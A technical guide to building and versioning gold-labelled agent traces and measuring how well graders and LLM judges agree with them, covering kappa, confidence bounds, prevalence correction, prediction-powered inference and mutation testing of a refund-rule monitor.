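If the recording of trace 2 stops after step 3, the next call could be a legal refund of A or an illegal refund of B, so the label has to be Leucker and Schallhart's third verdict, "inconclusive". *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2024) gives the usual definition for a logic that describes sequences of events. Given the trace so far, a rule is true if every possible continuation satisfies it, false if none does, and undecided otherwise.

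If this definition is applied strictly, no trace passes the refund rule while its run can still continue, because the agent could make an illegal refund at the next step. Even trace 1 is "not yet decided" until the run is over. A gold trace labelled "pass" therefore needs a record that the run had finished. This record isn't necessary for a "fail", since nothing after step 5 can repair trace 3. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) explains that a monitor observes only the beginning of a behaviour that may never end, but that the beginning is sometimes enough for a definite answer. Another option is to label each refund instead of the whole run. The refund in trace 2 is legal as soon as it happens, whatever the agent does later.

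Rules about future steps are harder to label. If the agent must confirm every refund to the customer within three steps, and the recording ends one step after a refund without a confirmation, the label is "not yet decided". Without the three-step limit, no recording of an ongoing run could fail, because the confirmation might still come. It couldn't pass either, because the agent might make another refund and never confirm it. *A Counting Semantics for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite Traces* (2018) says the main disadvantage of the three-valued approach is that most verdicts are inconclusive. It describes splitting the inconclusive verdict into "presumably true" and "presumably false", depending on what the system still has to do. For gold traces, putting a deadline in the rule is usually simpler.

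A longer recording doesn't always let a labeller decide whether a trace satisfies a rule. *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2020) distinguishes the beginnings of traces that further events could settle from "ugly" ones that no finite extension can settle. If a labeller finds an ugly one, the rule needs rewriting.

People sometimes use "not yet decided" for two other situations that need labels of their own.

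| Label | When it applies | Example under the refund rule |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet decided | The run may continue, and later steps could change the verdict | The recording stops before any refund |
| Not covered | The run has finished, and the rule's condition never arose | The customer only asked about opening hours |
| Cannot be assessed | The record lacks evidence that the rule needs | The log omits order numbers |

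Under the literal refund rule, a finished run without a refund passes, but such runs are worth counting separately. Tan and colleagues call them "not covered". Suppose 90 of 100 clean traces contain no refund. A grader that flags every refund would still pass those 90, so its specificity would be 90% even though it gets every legal refund wrong.

Kadu and colleagues use the verdict "monitor error" for checks that nobody can assess, and never count it as a pass. Counting it as a fail would also be misleading. Yin and colleagues note that some graders catch their own internal error and return "fail", even though they may not have finished the check. Nobody can distinguish such a "fail" from a real rejection by the verdict alone. A grader that can only return pass or fail can't match any of the three labels in the table, so the gold set should state in advance how to score that grader on such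 traces.

### Labelling a rubric criterion by criterion

A rubric combines several judgements into one score. Suppose a support conversation earns one point each for verifying the customer's identity, checking eligibility in time and stating the correct amount. The gold labels are yes, no and yes, and an LLM judge answers no, yes and yes. Both totals are two out of three, although the judge got two criteria wrong. If the gold set stored only totals, this would count as perfect agreement.

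People should label each criterion, citing evidence for each one, before they calculate a total. This order makes it harder to start from a general impression of the conversation and adjust the details to fit. Anthropic similarly suggests a separate call to the automated judge for each dimension of the rubric. For search tasks, Shi and colleagues label individual items within an answer, because a long answer can contain both correct and incorrect entries.

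How to combine the criteria is a separate decision that the written rule should state. Anthropic mentions weighted scores with a threshold, requiring every check to pass, and mixtures of the two. The conversation above would pass if two points were enough but fail if all three were required. If a team keeps the label for each criterion, it can change the threshold and recalculate every total without rereading the traces.

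### Experts, construction and models as sources of labels

An expert can judge situations that nobody planned for, such as the $140 refund split into two payments of $70. But expert time is expensive, and experts make slips on long traces. They also fill gaps in a rule with their own assumptions, which may differ between experts. A second labeller will expose many slips and some of those differences, but won't catch a misreading that both labellers share.

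A label by construction comes from knowing how someone built the trace. Mohammadi takes correct runs from a simulated support desk and changes one step in each, so the fault and its location are known exactly. Yin and colleagues assign each label from the task requirements and the change they made, before running any grader. This method takes little work and doesn't depend on anyone's reading of a long trace. The typical error is a change that doesn't have the intended effect. For example, someone might delete the eligibility check at step 1 to make the refund at step 4 illegal, but miss that the agent checked the same order again at step 3. The trace would then be labelled "fail" even though it complies with the rule. Constructed faults are also limited to what their builder thought of, so they may not resemble the faults that real agents commit.

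Yin and colleagues reduce labelling errors by running each benchmark's own grader on the constructed cases and using the task requirements to resolve every disagreement between grader and label. This can expose bad graders as well as bad labels, and it led them to remove 45 of their 267 initial tasks because the benchmarks' graders were defective. In 35 of those, the grader counted skipped tests as passed. They warn that agreement between the grader and the label doesn't prove either correct.

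Language models can label far more traces than people can, and they can help find relevant passages in long records. Their labels are less reliable, at least in the study by Tan and colleagues, where an LLM judge matched the human labels on 294 of 359 pairs (81.9%), compared with 343 for the two people. The typical weakness of using models is that they can share mistakes with one another and with the judge under test. Shi and colleagues labelled 27 of their 516 runs by a majority vote of six models. One of the six was GPT-5, which was also one of the judges later scored against the labels. On those 27 runs, GPT-5's score partly measures agreement with itself.

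Having a person review the model's labels should help, but only if the reviewer works through the steps. Someone who sees a suggested verdict with a fluent explanation may just accept it. Dong and colleagues avoided this problem by not showing their human labellers the models' answers, though this took more work. For the refund rule, it would probably be best to construct the boundary cases and have two people label the random sample independently, using a model only to locate the relevant calls.

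### Freezing and versioning the set

Once the labels are ready, the team should store each trace with its label, reason, deciding step and the version of the rule, and make no further edits to these records. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, will reveal any later change. Yin and colleagues link every recorded decision to the contents of the test case and the version of the grader that produced it. Without that link, nobody can tell whether a changed result came from the grader, the trace or the label.

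If someone finds a wrong label after the labels are frozen, the team should publish a new version, keep the old one and rerun the grader on both. Kekatos and colleagues handled a correction to their monitor in a similar way. They had frozen their keywords before measuring any outcomes and later found two matching errors. After they corrected these, the monitor flagged 70.1% of successful attacks, up from 61.6%, and 29.3% of harmless runs, down from 31.7%. The correction favoured their method and came after they had seen results, so it was important that they reported both sets of figures.

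The grader needs a fixed version too. Tan and colleagues froze their judge's prompt only after comparing its labels with the human ones, which is reasonable if the comparison led to no changes. If a team revises the prompt after reading the disagreements, the measured agreement applies to the old prompt, and testing the new one on the same traces will tend to overstate its agreement with the human labels. To test the new prompt, the team needs gold traces that it set aside at the start and hasn't used for tuning.

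## Measuring agreement and its uncertainty

Once the labels are frozen, running the grader on the gold traces gives each trace two verdicts, the grader's and the gold label. These can combine in four ways. Most published measures of a grader are ratios calculated from the number of traces in each combination, and the same grader can look excellent on one measure and useless on another.

### The two-by-two table

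Suppose an invented grader runs on 2,000 traces, of which 100 (5%) are faulty.

| | Gold label: faulty | Gold label: clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader flags | 80 | 95 | 175 |
| Grader passes | 20 | 1,805 | 1,825 |
| Total | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

- Sensitivity is the share of faulty traces that the grader flags: 80 of 100, or 0.80.
- Specificity is the share of clean traces that it passes: 1,805 of 1,900, or 0.95.
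- Precision is the share of flagged traces that are truly faulty: 80 of 175, or 0.46.
- Raw agreement is the share of all traces on which the two verdicts match: 1,885 of 2,000, or 94.25%.

A grader that passes everything would match the gold label on all 1,900 clean traces and miss all 100 faulty ones. Its raw agreement would be 95%, slightly higher than that of the grader that catches 80 faults. Its sensitivity would be 0, so a report should give sensitivity and specificity alongside any agreement figure.

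Some LLM judges come close to this in practice. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a project at the National University of Singapore, had 14 language models assess feedback that the same 14 models had written on 366 buggy programs by high-school students. The judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. If 5% of the feedback were invalid, a judge with exactly those two rates would still be right about 92% of the time. A majority vote of all 14 judges reduced the largest error in a model's estimated quality only from 17.6% to 14.8%. Rejecting feedback whenever at least four judges objected reduced it to 2.8%.

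AICET counts a valid output as the positive result, so its 96% "true positive rate" would be called specificity for a grader that looks for faults. Many papers on LLM judges also count valid outputs as positive. Readers can compare a published sensitivity with their own only if both treat the same verdict as positive.

### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa is an attempt to give no credit for agreement that would arise by chance:

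κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often the two verdicts would match if the grader and the labeller kept their overall rates but gave their verdicts independently. The grader in the table flags 8.75% of traces, and the labeller marks 5% as faulty. By chance, both verdicts would be "faulty" on 0.0875 × 0.05 = 0.0044 of traces and "clean" on 0.9125 × 0.95 = 0.8669, for a total of 0.8713. Observed agreement is 0.9425, so kappa is (0.9425 − 0.8713) / (1 − 0.8713), or 0.55. For the grader that passes everything, observed and chance agreement are both 0.95, so kappa is 0.

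Kappa improves on raw agreement, but it also depends on how common faults are. The next table keeps the grader's sensitivity at 0.80 and specificity at 0.95 and changes only the share of faulty traces.

| Faulty traces | Raw agreement | Kappa | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.85% | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| 5% | 94.25% | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| 50% | 87.50% | 0.75 | 0.94 |

As faults become rarer, false alarms start to outnumber the faults caught, so kappa and precision fall while raw agreement rises. The same grader could have a kappa of 0.75 on a balanced gold set and 0.22 on a random sample of traffic. Verbal scales that call 0.22 "fair" and 0.75 "substantial" do not account for how common faults are in the sample.

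In the extreme case, every gold label is the same and kappa carries no information. Norman and colleagues describe this problem with RewardBench, a benchmark in which a judge picks the better of two answers. The standard loading script always puts the better answer first, so the correct label is always "A" and every judge gets a kappa of 0. After they randomised the order, the same 21 judges had kappas between 0.616 and 0.898.

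### An audit with a kappa of 0.29

An audit of trace graders by Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, illustrates how far raw agreement and kappa can diverge. They studied agents solving school arithmetic problems with a calculator that returned a wrong value on about 15% of calls. They tested several detectors, which are scripts that label what an agent did. One detector labels whether the agent checked a result, and it counts a check whenever the agent sends the calculator an expression it already sent in an earlier step.

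A member of the team reviewed 81 traces on which this label was comparable, and agreed with the detector on 67 of them (82.7%). The published counts give the whole table:

| | Reviewer: checked | Reviewer: did not check |
|---|---|---|
| Detector: checked | 4 | 12 |
| Detector: did not check | 2 | 63 |

The reviewer answered "did not check" for 75 of the 81 traces. Chance agreement is therefore high, at 0.758, and kappa is (0.827 − 0.758) / (1 − 0.758), or 0.29. A detector that always answered "did not check" would have had a raw agreement of 92.6%, about ten points higher than the real detector's. The real detector found 4 of the 6 real checks, but only 4 of the 16 checks it reported were real.

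All 12 false reports occurred because the detector treats any repeated call as a check. An agent stuck in a loop repeats its calls without checking anything. In the two missed cases, the agent said that the calculator was wrong and explained why, but didn't repeat the call. Ten of the 14 disagreements came from one model, nemotron-3-ultra, and three of the six models had none, so using the detector to compare how often the models check their work would be unfair.

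The reviewer chose the traces partly by following the detectors' flags, which probably brought in more difficult cases than a random sample would have. But the reviewer could also see the automatic labels, which makes agreement more likely. To test both problems, the team asked two more annotators to label 40 randomly drawn traces without seeing any earlier labels. One agreed with the detector on 31 traces (kappa 0.28) and the other on 27 (kappa −0.18). A negative kappa means less agreement than chance would produce.

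The two annotators agreed on 30 of the 40 traces, for a kappa of 0.29. This was no better than the first annotator's agreement with the detector. Both annotators matched the automatic label for whether the final answer was correct on all 40 traces, so carelessness probably doesn't explain their disagreement. Whether the agent really checked the result is hard to judge from a trace, and a better script can't fix that. The rule first needs a clearer definition of checking.

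### Exact match

Developers often validate an LLM judge with exact match, the share of items on which its verdict equals the human one. Norman and colleagues compared exact match with kappa for 21 judges. On MT-Bench, where people compared two chatbot answers and could call a tie, exact match ranged from 0.79 to 0.85 and kappa from 0.38 to 0.51. Every judge, including the newest models, had a gap of between 33.8 and 41.3 percentage points. The gap averaged about 24 points on JudgeBench, whose labels concern objective correctness, and about 10 on RewardBench.

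Chance agreement, the paper's explanation for the gap, can't account for all of it. If the three labels were about equally common, chance agreement would be about one third, which would reduce an exact match of 0.85 to a kappa of about 0.78. The exact-match figure leaves out every comparison that people called a tie, whereas kappa apparently includes them. Therefore, much of the remaining gap probably comes from how the judges handled ties. An exact-match figure still needs a chance-corrected one beside it, and both should cover the same items.

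Agreement measured on one kind of task is weak evidence of agreement on another. Ranked by kappa, Llama 3.3 70B was fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench.

### Agreement between people

A kappa of 0.6 between a grader and the gold labels is easier to interpret if two people have labelled the same traces. If they reach 0.9 with each other, the grader is missing something that people can see. If they also reach only 0.6, either the rule is vague or the traces are hard to label.

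A grader can agree with human labellers more often than they agree with each other, so the human agreement rate isn't a strict ceiling on a grader's score, though people often treat it as one. Suppose two people each give the right verdict 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. On a pass-or-fail question, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. A perfect grader would agree with each of them 90% of the time.

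In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025) found that some language models agreed with human experts slightly more than the experts agreed with each other. Three experts and 54 models scored 1,994 answers against reference answers as wrong, partly right or right. Kappa averaged 0.801 between pairs of experts and 0.813 between the best model, Mixtral 8x22B, and the individual experts. The team classed four models as more consistent than people typically are, using a threshold that depended on how much the three expert pairings in each comparison varied. They add that such consistency could mean greater reliability or an oversimplified reading of difficult answers.

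Human agreement can be too high a standard, because a correct grader will disagree with two people who misread the rule in the same way. When human agreement is low, matching it doesn't show that a grader is good. The detector of checks matched one annotator about as well as the other annotator did, but this doesn't show that it detects checks as well as a person.

Han and colleagues also explain why correlation is a poor substitute for agreement. A judge that scored every answer 0.3 points too low could rank the answers almost perfectly and still fail many that deserve to pass. In their study, 36 of the 54 judges passed a correlation threshold of 0.80, but nine of those did not score high enough on kappa.

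### What a perfect score leaves open

All of these ratios are estimates from a limited number of traces. If a grader raises no false alarm on 100 clean gold traces, its measured specificity is 1.00, but its true false-alarm rate may be above zero. The Clopper-Pearson interval gives the range of true rates that are compatible with the count. If the true false-alarm rate is f, the chance of seeing no false alarm in n clean traces is (1 − f)ⁿ. The upper end of a 95% interval is the value of f at which this chance falls to 2.5%:

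f = 1 − 0.025^(1/n).

For n = 100, this gives 3.6%. The 3% that some people quote is a one-sided 95% bound. Adeniji and colleagues report intervals of this kind for their detectors. The interval is 94.6% to 100% for the detector of correct answers, which matched the reviewer on all 67 traces, and 81.5% to 100% for the detector that matched on all 18.

A false-alarm rate of 3.6% sounds harmless, but its effect on precision can be large when faults are rare. If π is the share of traffic that is faulty and s the sensitivity,

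precision = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f).

Suppose the same grader flagged 12 of 14 faulty gold traces, a sensitivity of 0.857. In 10,000 new traces with 500 faulty ones, it should flag about 429 of the faults. If it never raises a false alarm, precision is 1.00. If its false-alarm rate is 3.6%, it also flags about 344 clean traces, and precision drops to about 0.55, meaning almost half the flagged traces are clean. The perfect result on 100 clean traces is compatible with both false-alarm rates. If only 1% of the traffic were faulty, precision could be as low as 0.19.

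The sensitivity is even less certain, because it comes from only 14 faulty traces. Its interval runs from 57% to 98%, so the grader might miss anywhere from about 9 to more than 200 out of 500 faults.

### How many gold traces are enough

The same calculation shows how large a gold set must be to meet a target. The table gives the number of clean traces it takes to bring the upper 95% bound on the false-alarm rate down to a given value. The numbers also apply to faulty traces and the miss rate.

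| Target upper bound | Traces needed with no error | Traces needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36 | 54 |
| 5% | 72 | 110 |
| 2% | 183 | 277 |
| 1% | 368 | 555 |

Halving the bound takes about twice as many traces, and a single error raises the number needed by about half. It's sensible to plan for at least one error, since a gold set that is just large enough when the grader makes no errors will be too small if the grader makes one.

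A precision target can be much more demanding. To show that precision is at least 0.9 when 5% of traffic is faulty, taking the sensitivity of 0.857 as known, the tester has to show that the false-alarm rate is below 0.5%. That requires about 735 clean traces with no false alarms. Showing that the miss rate is below 5% takes 72 faulty traces with no misses, but faulty traces are rare, so a random sample would need about 1,440 traces to contain that many. Deliberately selecting typical faulty traces takes less work.

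These numbers are valid only if every trace is an independent draw from the traffic the grader will judge. Ten near-copies of one trace add much less information than ten unrelated traces. Adeniji and colleagues recorded 460 opportunities for a model to rely on a corrupted calculator result, and it never did. If those opportunities were independent, the upper bound on the rate would be 0.8%. But they came from at most 30 runs, some of which looped and called the calculator over a hundred times. Counting by run, zero out of 30 gives an upper bound of about 12% on the share of runs in which the model relies on a corrupted result.

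### Correcting the reported fault rate

Often the aim is to estimate how many runs are faulty overall, and individual verdicts matter less. The flagged share is a poor estimate because it includes false alarms and leaves out missed faults. If sensitivity and specificity are known, it's possible to solve for the true rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests:

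true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The observed flag rate is the rate of faults caught plus the rate of false alarms, π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity), where π is the true fault rate. Solving for π gives (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1). If a grader with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 12% of traffic, the true rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.75, or 9.3%. In 1,000 traces, about 93 are faulty, and the grader catches about 75 of them and raises about 45 false alarms, for a total of 120 flags.

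*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this correction to LLM judges. Without it, a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones overstates accuracy when the true figure is below 75% and understates it when the true figure is higher. In 10,000 simulated evaluations per setting with such a judge, the usual 95% interval around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values where the two kinds of error cancelled. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time.

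### Carrying the uncertainty over

The accuracy of the corrected rate depends on how accurately sensitivity and specificity were estimated. Suppose the specificity of 0.95 came from 100 clean gold traces, 95 of which the grader passed. Its exact confidence interval runs from about 0.887 to 0.984. Using those endpoints in the formula gives corrected rates of 1% and 13%. That range ignores any uncertainty in the sensitivity and in the 12%.

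A formula that combines all the sources is

variance ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)² c(1 − c)/m₀ + π² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)².

Here p is the flagged share of n traces, π is the corrected rate, c is the specificity measured on m₀ clean gold traces, and s is the sensitivity measured on m₁ faulty ones. With 2,000 traces of traffic, 100 clean gold traces and 50 faulty ones, the 95% interval around a corrected rate of 9.3% runs from 3.7% to 15.0%. If the specificity and sensitivity were known exactly, it would run from 7.4% to 11.2%. Grading more traffic would barely narrow the interval, since 83% of the variance comes from estimating the specificity.

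The formula can also help in choosing which gold traces to add. Under the allocation rule that Lee and colleagues derive, this grader needs nearly four clean gold traces for every faulty one. They recommend labelling a small pilot set first to estimate the two rates, which nobody knows in advance. In one of their examples, the judge accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. Even if that judge grades unlimited traffic, getting an interval less than 10 points wide takes about 200 labels.

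Another way to carry over the uncertainty is to redraw the data many times and see how much the answer changes. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared reviews of scientific papers and used an automated classifier to find similar pairs. The classifier correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. In each of 10,000 rounds, the calculation resampled the 82 papers, drew a new sensitivity and specificity from those counts and applied the correction. Resampling whole papers accounts for the dependence between pairs from the same paper.

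This method understates the uncertainty when the grader makes no errors on the gold traces. A simulation that starts from a specificity of 1.00 draws 1.00 every time, even though 100 clean traces without a false alarm are still consistent with a false-alarm rate of 3.6%. Lee and colleagues avoid this by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each count from the gold set. In the example above, their full method moves the interval from 3.7%–15.0% to about 2.1%–14.5%.

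Very small gold sets can produce impossible answers. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used an LLM judge to estimate how often the items a model recommended existed in a catalogue. For the film catalogue MovieLens, only three of the hand-labelled items were missing, so one of the judge's two rates depended on those three examples. After the correction, three of the four MovieLens figures were below zero. A negative rate is obviously wrong, but the same shortage of labels can also produce a wrong figure that looks reasonable.

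An overall rate can be nearly right even when many individual verdicts are wrong. The judge in that paper made 24 errors on the labelled items, but 8 were in one direction and 16 in the other, so they partly cancelled and the estimated rate was off by only four points. That is accurate enough for a summary statistic, but all 24 errors would affect anyone using the verdicts to decide which items to remove.

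### When the correction is valid

The correction works only if the gold labels are right and the grader has the same sensitivity and specificity on the gold traces as on the traffic. Sensitivity and specificity must also add up to more than 1, because a grader for which they total exactly 1 does no better than guessing.

The Rogan-Gladen correction doesn't need a gold set with the same share of faulty traces as the traffic. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) confirmed this while comparing the correction with its own method, which learns to convert a judge's scores into expected human ratings. About 51% of the answers in the test data were correct, and the experiment varied that share from 30% to 70% in the labelled set. The Rogan-Gladen estimate stayed within 0.7 points of the truth on average, while the paper's own method was off by up to 14 points. This is fairly strong evidence because it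 favours the competing method, although the paper's own method was more efficient with the same number of labels when the two sets had the same share of correct answers.

The faulty and clean traces in the gold set do need to be of the same kinds as those in real traffic. Suppose the gold set contains mostly obvious faults and the grader catches 80% of them, but it would catch only 50% of the subtler faults in real traffic. The corrected rate would be 9.3% when the right figure is 15.6%, and the calculation would not reveal the error. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* has a similar gap in its comparison of reviewers. Its labelled pairs always involved an AI reviewer, so it had to assume that the classifier was equally accurate on pairs of human reviewers, which the paper calls plausible but untested.

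It may also be better to skip the grader and count the faults in a random sample of human-labelled traces. Lee and colleagues worked out when the grader's corrected estimate has a smaller variance than this direct count. If sensitivity and specificity are equal and the grader can process unlimited traces, both must be at least about 0.85 when half the traces are faulty, and higher at any other fault rate. By the same formula, both must be at least about 0.96 when 5% are faulty. The team tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and none met the condition. On the easier AlpacaEval benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini did.

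### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference uses the grader's verdicts on a large body of traffic to make an estimate from a small labelled sample more precise. It takes the share of traffic that the grader flags and subtracts the grader's average error on the labelled sample. Suppose someone labels 200 randomly chosen traces. The grader flags 26 of them (13%), but only 20 (10%) are faulty, so it overstates the rate by three percentage points. If it flags 12% of the remaining traffic, the estimate is 9%. The method does not require calculating sensitivity or specificity.

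Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples this estimate has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction, if the labelled traces are a random sample of the traffic. They also study PPI++, a refinement that gives the grader's verdicts an adjustable weight. At a weight of 0, only the human labels count, and at 1 the method is ordinary prediction-powered inference. The best weight depends on how informative the grader is.

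Their formulas can be used to compare the methods for the grader with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. Suppose 5% of traces are faulty, someone has labelled a random sample of 400, and the grader has run on a very large amount of traffic.

| Method | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Count the faults in the 400 labels | ±2.1 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±3.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±2.3 points |
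| PPI++ with the best weight | ±1.7 points |

The Rogan-Gladen correction and ordinary prediction-powered inference are both worse here than ignoring the grader. Only PPI++ benefits from the grader, by giving its verdicts a weight of about 0.45. Because faults are rare and the grader has a 5% false-alarm rate, most of its flags are wrong, so relying fully on them adds more noise than information.

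This advantage depends on labelling a random sample. If the labelled traces were instead a balanced gold set, with half of them faulty, the same grader would appear to understate the fault rate by 7.5 points. Ordinary prediction-powered inference would add those 7.5 points to the 8.75% of traffic that the grader flagged and estimate a fault rate of 16.25%, when the true rate is 5%. Rogan-Gladen would still give 5%, which is why Lee and colleagues prefer this older correction. PPI++ is the better choice with a fresh random sample, while Rogan-Gladen is better with a constructed or balanced gold set, as long as the constructed faults resemble the real ones.

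*LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) tried using prediction-powered inference to rank models on three benchmarks. With human labels for 5% of the items, the estimated ranking correlated with the true one at 0.77 on the science benchmark GPQA and 0.79 on the mathematics benchmark Omni-MATH. The intervals were wide, at 0.45 to 0.89 for GPQA and 0.49 to 0.91 for Omni-MATH. A small labelled sample was useful for an approximate ranking but left the order of close competitors uncertain.

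### Comparing two models

Measuring a judge's sensitivity and specificity once and using them to correct its verdicts on every model saves labelling, but it can make a comparison between models less accurate. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B with questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. On the biology questions, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, placed it 12.7 points behind. After correction with the shared rates, Gemma appeared to be 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points.

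The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Fiedler measures a judge by Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, where 0 means no better than guessing and 1 means perfect. J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, with an interval that included zero. Since J is the denominator of the correction, a small J magnifies any mismatch in the rates. Measuring the rates separately for each model removed the confident wrong answer, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. The PPI++ estimate of 14.9 points was in the right direction, but its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 points did not contain the true difference.

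Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, with intervals, before sharing any rates between models. This check would have exposed the problem in biology but not in mathematics, where the interval for the difference in J included zero. Gemma was truly 0.3 points ahead in mathematics, but the shared correction put it 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. PPI++, using labels from each model's own answers, put it 0.9 points behind, with an interval from 8.4 behind to 5.9 ahead. For a close comparison, each model needs its own labelled sample, even if the judge's error rates seem similar for both.

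## Altering the grader to test the gold traces

A grader can match every gold label and still have a fault that the gold traces never trigger. Suppose the refund monitor stops reading after the first refund in a trace. It would still get all five gold traces for the refund rule right, because each contains only one refund. One way to find such gaps is to break one part of the grader on purpose and see whether any verdict changes. If none does, the grader's agreement with the gold labels was no evidence that that part worked.

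### Mutation testing

Programmers call this method mutation testing when they apply it to ordinary software. They make a small change to a program, such as replacing "<" with "≤" or deleting a statement, and rerun its tests on the altered copy, called a mutant. A mutant is killed if any test fails and survives if they all pass. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

Richard Lipton proposed mutation testing as a student in 1971. In *Hints on Test Data Selection* (1978), DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward gave the main reason to expect it to work, which they called the coupling effect. In many cases, tests that uncover simple errors also uncover much more complex ones. Without this effect, a high mutation score would only show that the tests catch one-character slips.

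The method also assumes that when a competent programmer who understands the task writes an incorrect program, it is "close" to being right. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues limit their claim to such programmers in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* because no finite set of tests can prove an arbitrary program correct. The program could pass those tests and fail on every other input. Under this assumption, the tests only have to distinguish the correct program from its near misses, and mutants are a sample of those near misses.

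Here the grader is the program and the gold traces are its tests, so the mutation score measures how well the traces detect faults in the grader. A low score means that they would miss many faults, whether or not the grader has any. Mutation testing assumes that the program is nearly correct. This is reasonable for a short monitor written from a clear rule, but less convincing for an LLM judge, whose mistakes may have nothing to do with the wording of its prompt.

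### The procedure

1. Run the unaltered grader on all the gold traces and confirm that it returns every gold label.
2. Make one change to a copy of the grader.
3. Run the altered copy on all the gold traces.
4. If at least one verdict changed, record the mutant as killed and note which traces killed it. Otherwise, record it as a survivor.
5. Restore the original and repeat with the next change.
6. Read each survivor and work out why no verdict changed.

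If the unaltered grader already gets one trace wrong, a script that counts any disagreement with the gold labels as a kill will report a perfect score. Testers sometimes miss this because they skip the first step as a formality. Crashes need a separate count because a mutant that stops with an error doesn't show whether the gold traces would expose a wrong verdict.

Interpreting the surviving mutants takes the most thought. A gold trace kills a mutant only if the grader reaches the altered line, the alteration changes an intermediate result, and that change affects the verdict. The last condition often fails when a trace breaks two clauses. Suppose the agent checks order A at step 1 and refunds order B at step 5. The check is for the wrong order and also too early. A mutant that ignores order numbers still fails the trace because of the timing, and a mutant with a four-step window still fails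 it because of the order number. Both survive, although the trace seems to test both clauses. It is better to have a separate trace for each clause, or to compare the grader's stated reasons as well as its verdicts.

The same procedure works when the grader is a test suite, as in SWE-bench. The mutants are copies of the suite, each with one assertion deleted or loosened, and the gold cases are patches that people have judged correct or incorrect.

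### Six mutants of the refund monitor

Under the refund rule, a refund at step j needs a check of the same order at some step i with 1 ≤ j − i ≤ 3. Trace 1 passes with the check one step before the refund, and trace 2 passes with it three steps before. Trace 3 fails because the check is four steps before the refund, trace 4 because the check is on the wrong order, and trace 5 because the check comes after the refund.

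These traces kill five of the six mutants in the table below. The mutant that examines only the first refund survives. To kill it, the tester adds trace 6: check A at step 1, refund A at step 2, refund B at step 3. Nobody checked order B, so the gold label is "fail", but the mutant stops after the legal refund of A and passes the trace.

| Mutant | Altered condition | Killed by traces 1–5 | Killed by traces 1–6 |
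|---|---|---|---|
| "Less than" three steps instead of "at most" | 1 ≤ j − i < 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Window of four steps | 1 ≤ j − i ≤ 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Ignores the order number | A check of any order counts | 4 | 4, 6 |
| Accepts a later check | j − i ≤ 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Always passes | None | 3, 4, 5 | 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| Examines only the first refund | Original condition, first refund only | None | 6 |
| Mutation score | | 5/6 | 6/6 |

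The first mutant is stricter than the original monitor, so only a trace labelled "pass" can kill it. The other five are more lenient, so only traces labelled "fail" can kill them.

Trace 1 kills none of the six mutants, but it's the only trace that would kill a mutant requiring the check to come at least two steps before the refund. Trace 4 is also worth keeping, even though trace 6 kills every mutant that trace 4 kills. If a new version of the monitor passes trace 6, it may be ignoring order numbers or stopping after the first refund, and the verdict on trace 4 shows which.

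A score of 6/6 also depends on the choice of mutants. None of the six traces exposes a monitor that remembers only the latest check. Adding this mutant and the two-step one would lower the score to 7/8, and then adding the earlier trace "check A, check B, refund A" would raise it to 8/8. It is always possible to add more mutants, so the score should always come with the list of mutants used.

### Mutants that no trace can kill

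Some changes to a grader have no effect on any verdict. For example, replacing j − i ≤ 3 with j − i < 4 in the refund monitor leaves the rule the same, because step numbers are whole numbers. The altered copy is called an equivalent mutant. The course notes *Lecture 2* give an example from ordinary code, a function that returns a if a < b and otherwise returns b. Changing the condition to a ≤ b affects which one it returns only when the two numbers are equal, so the result is the same.

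No trace can distinguish an equivalent mutant from the original grader, so equivalent mutants don't belong in the score's denominator. If the tester added j − i < 4 to the original six mutants and counted it, the score could never exceed 6/7. But excluding survivors is also an easy way to inflate the score, and no general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent. The tester should therefore write down why each excluded mutant is equivalent.

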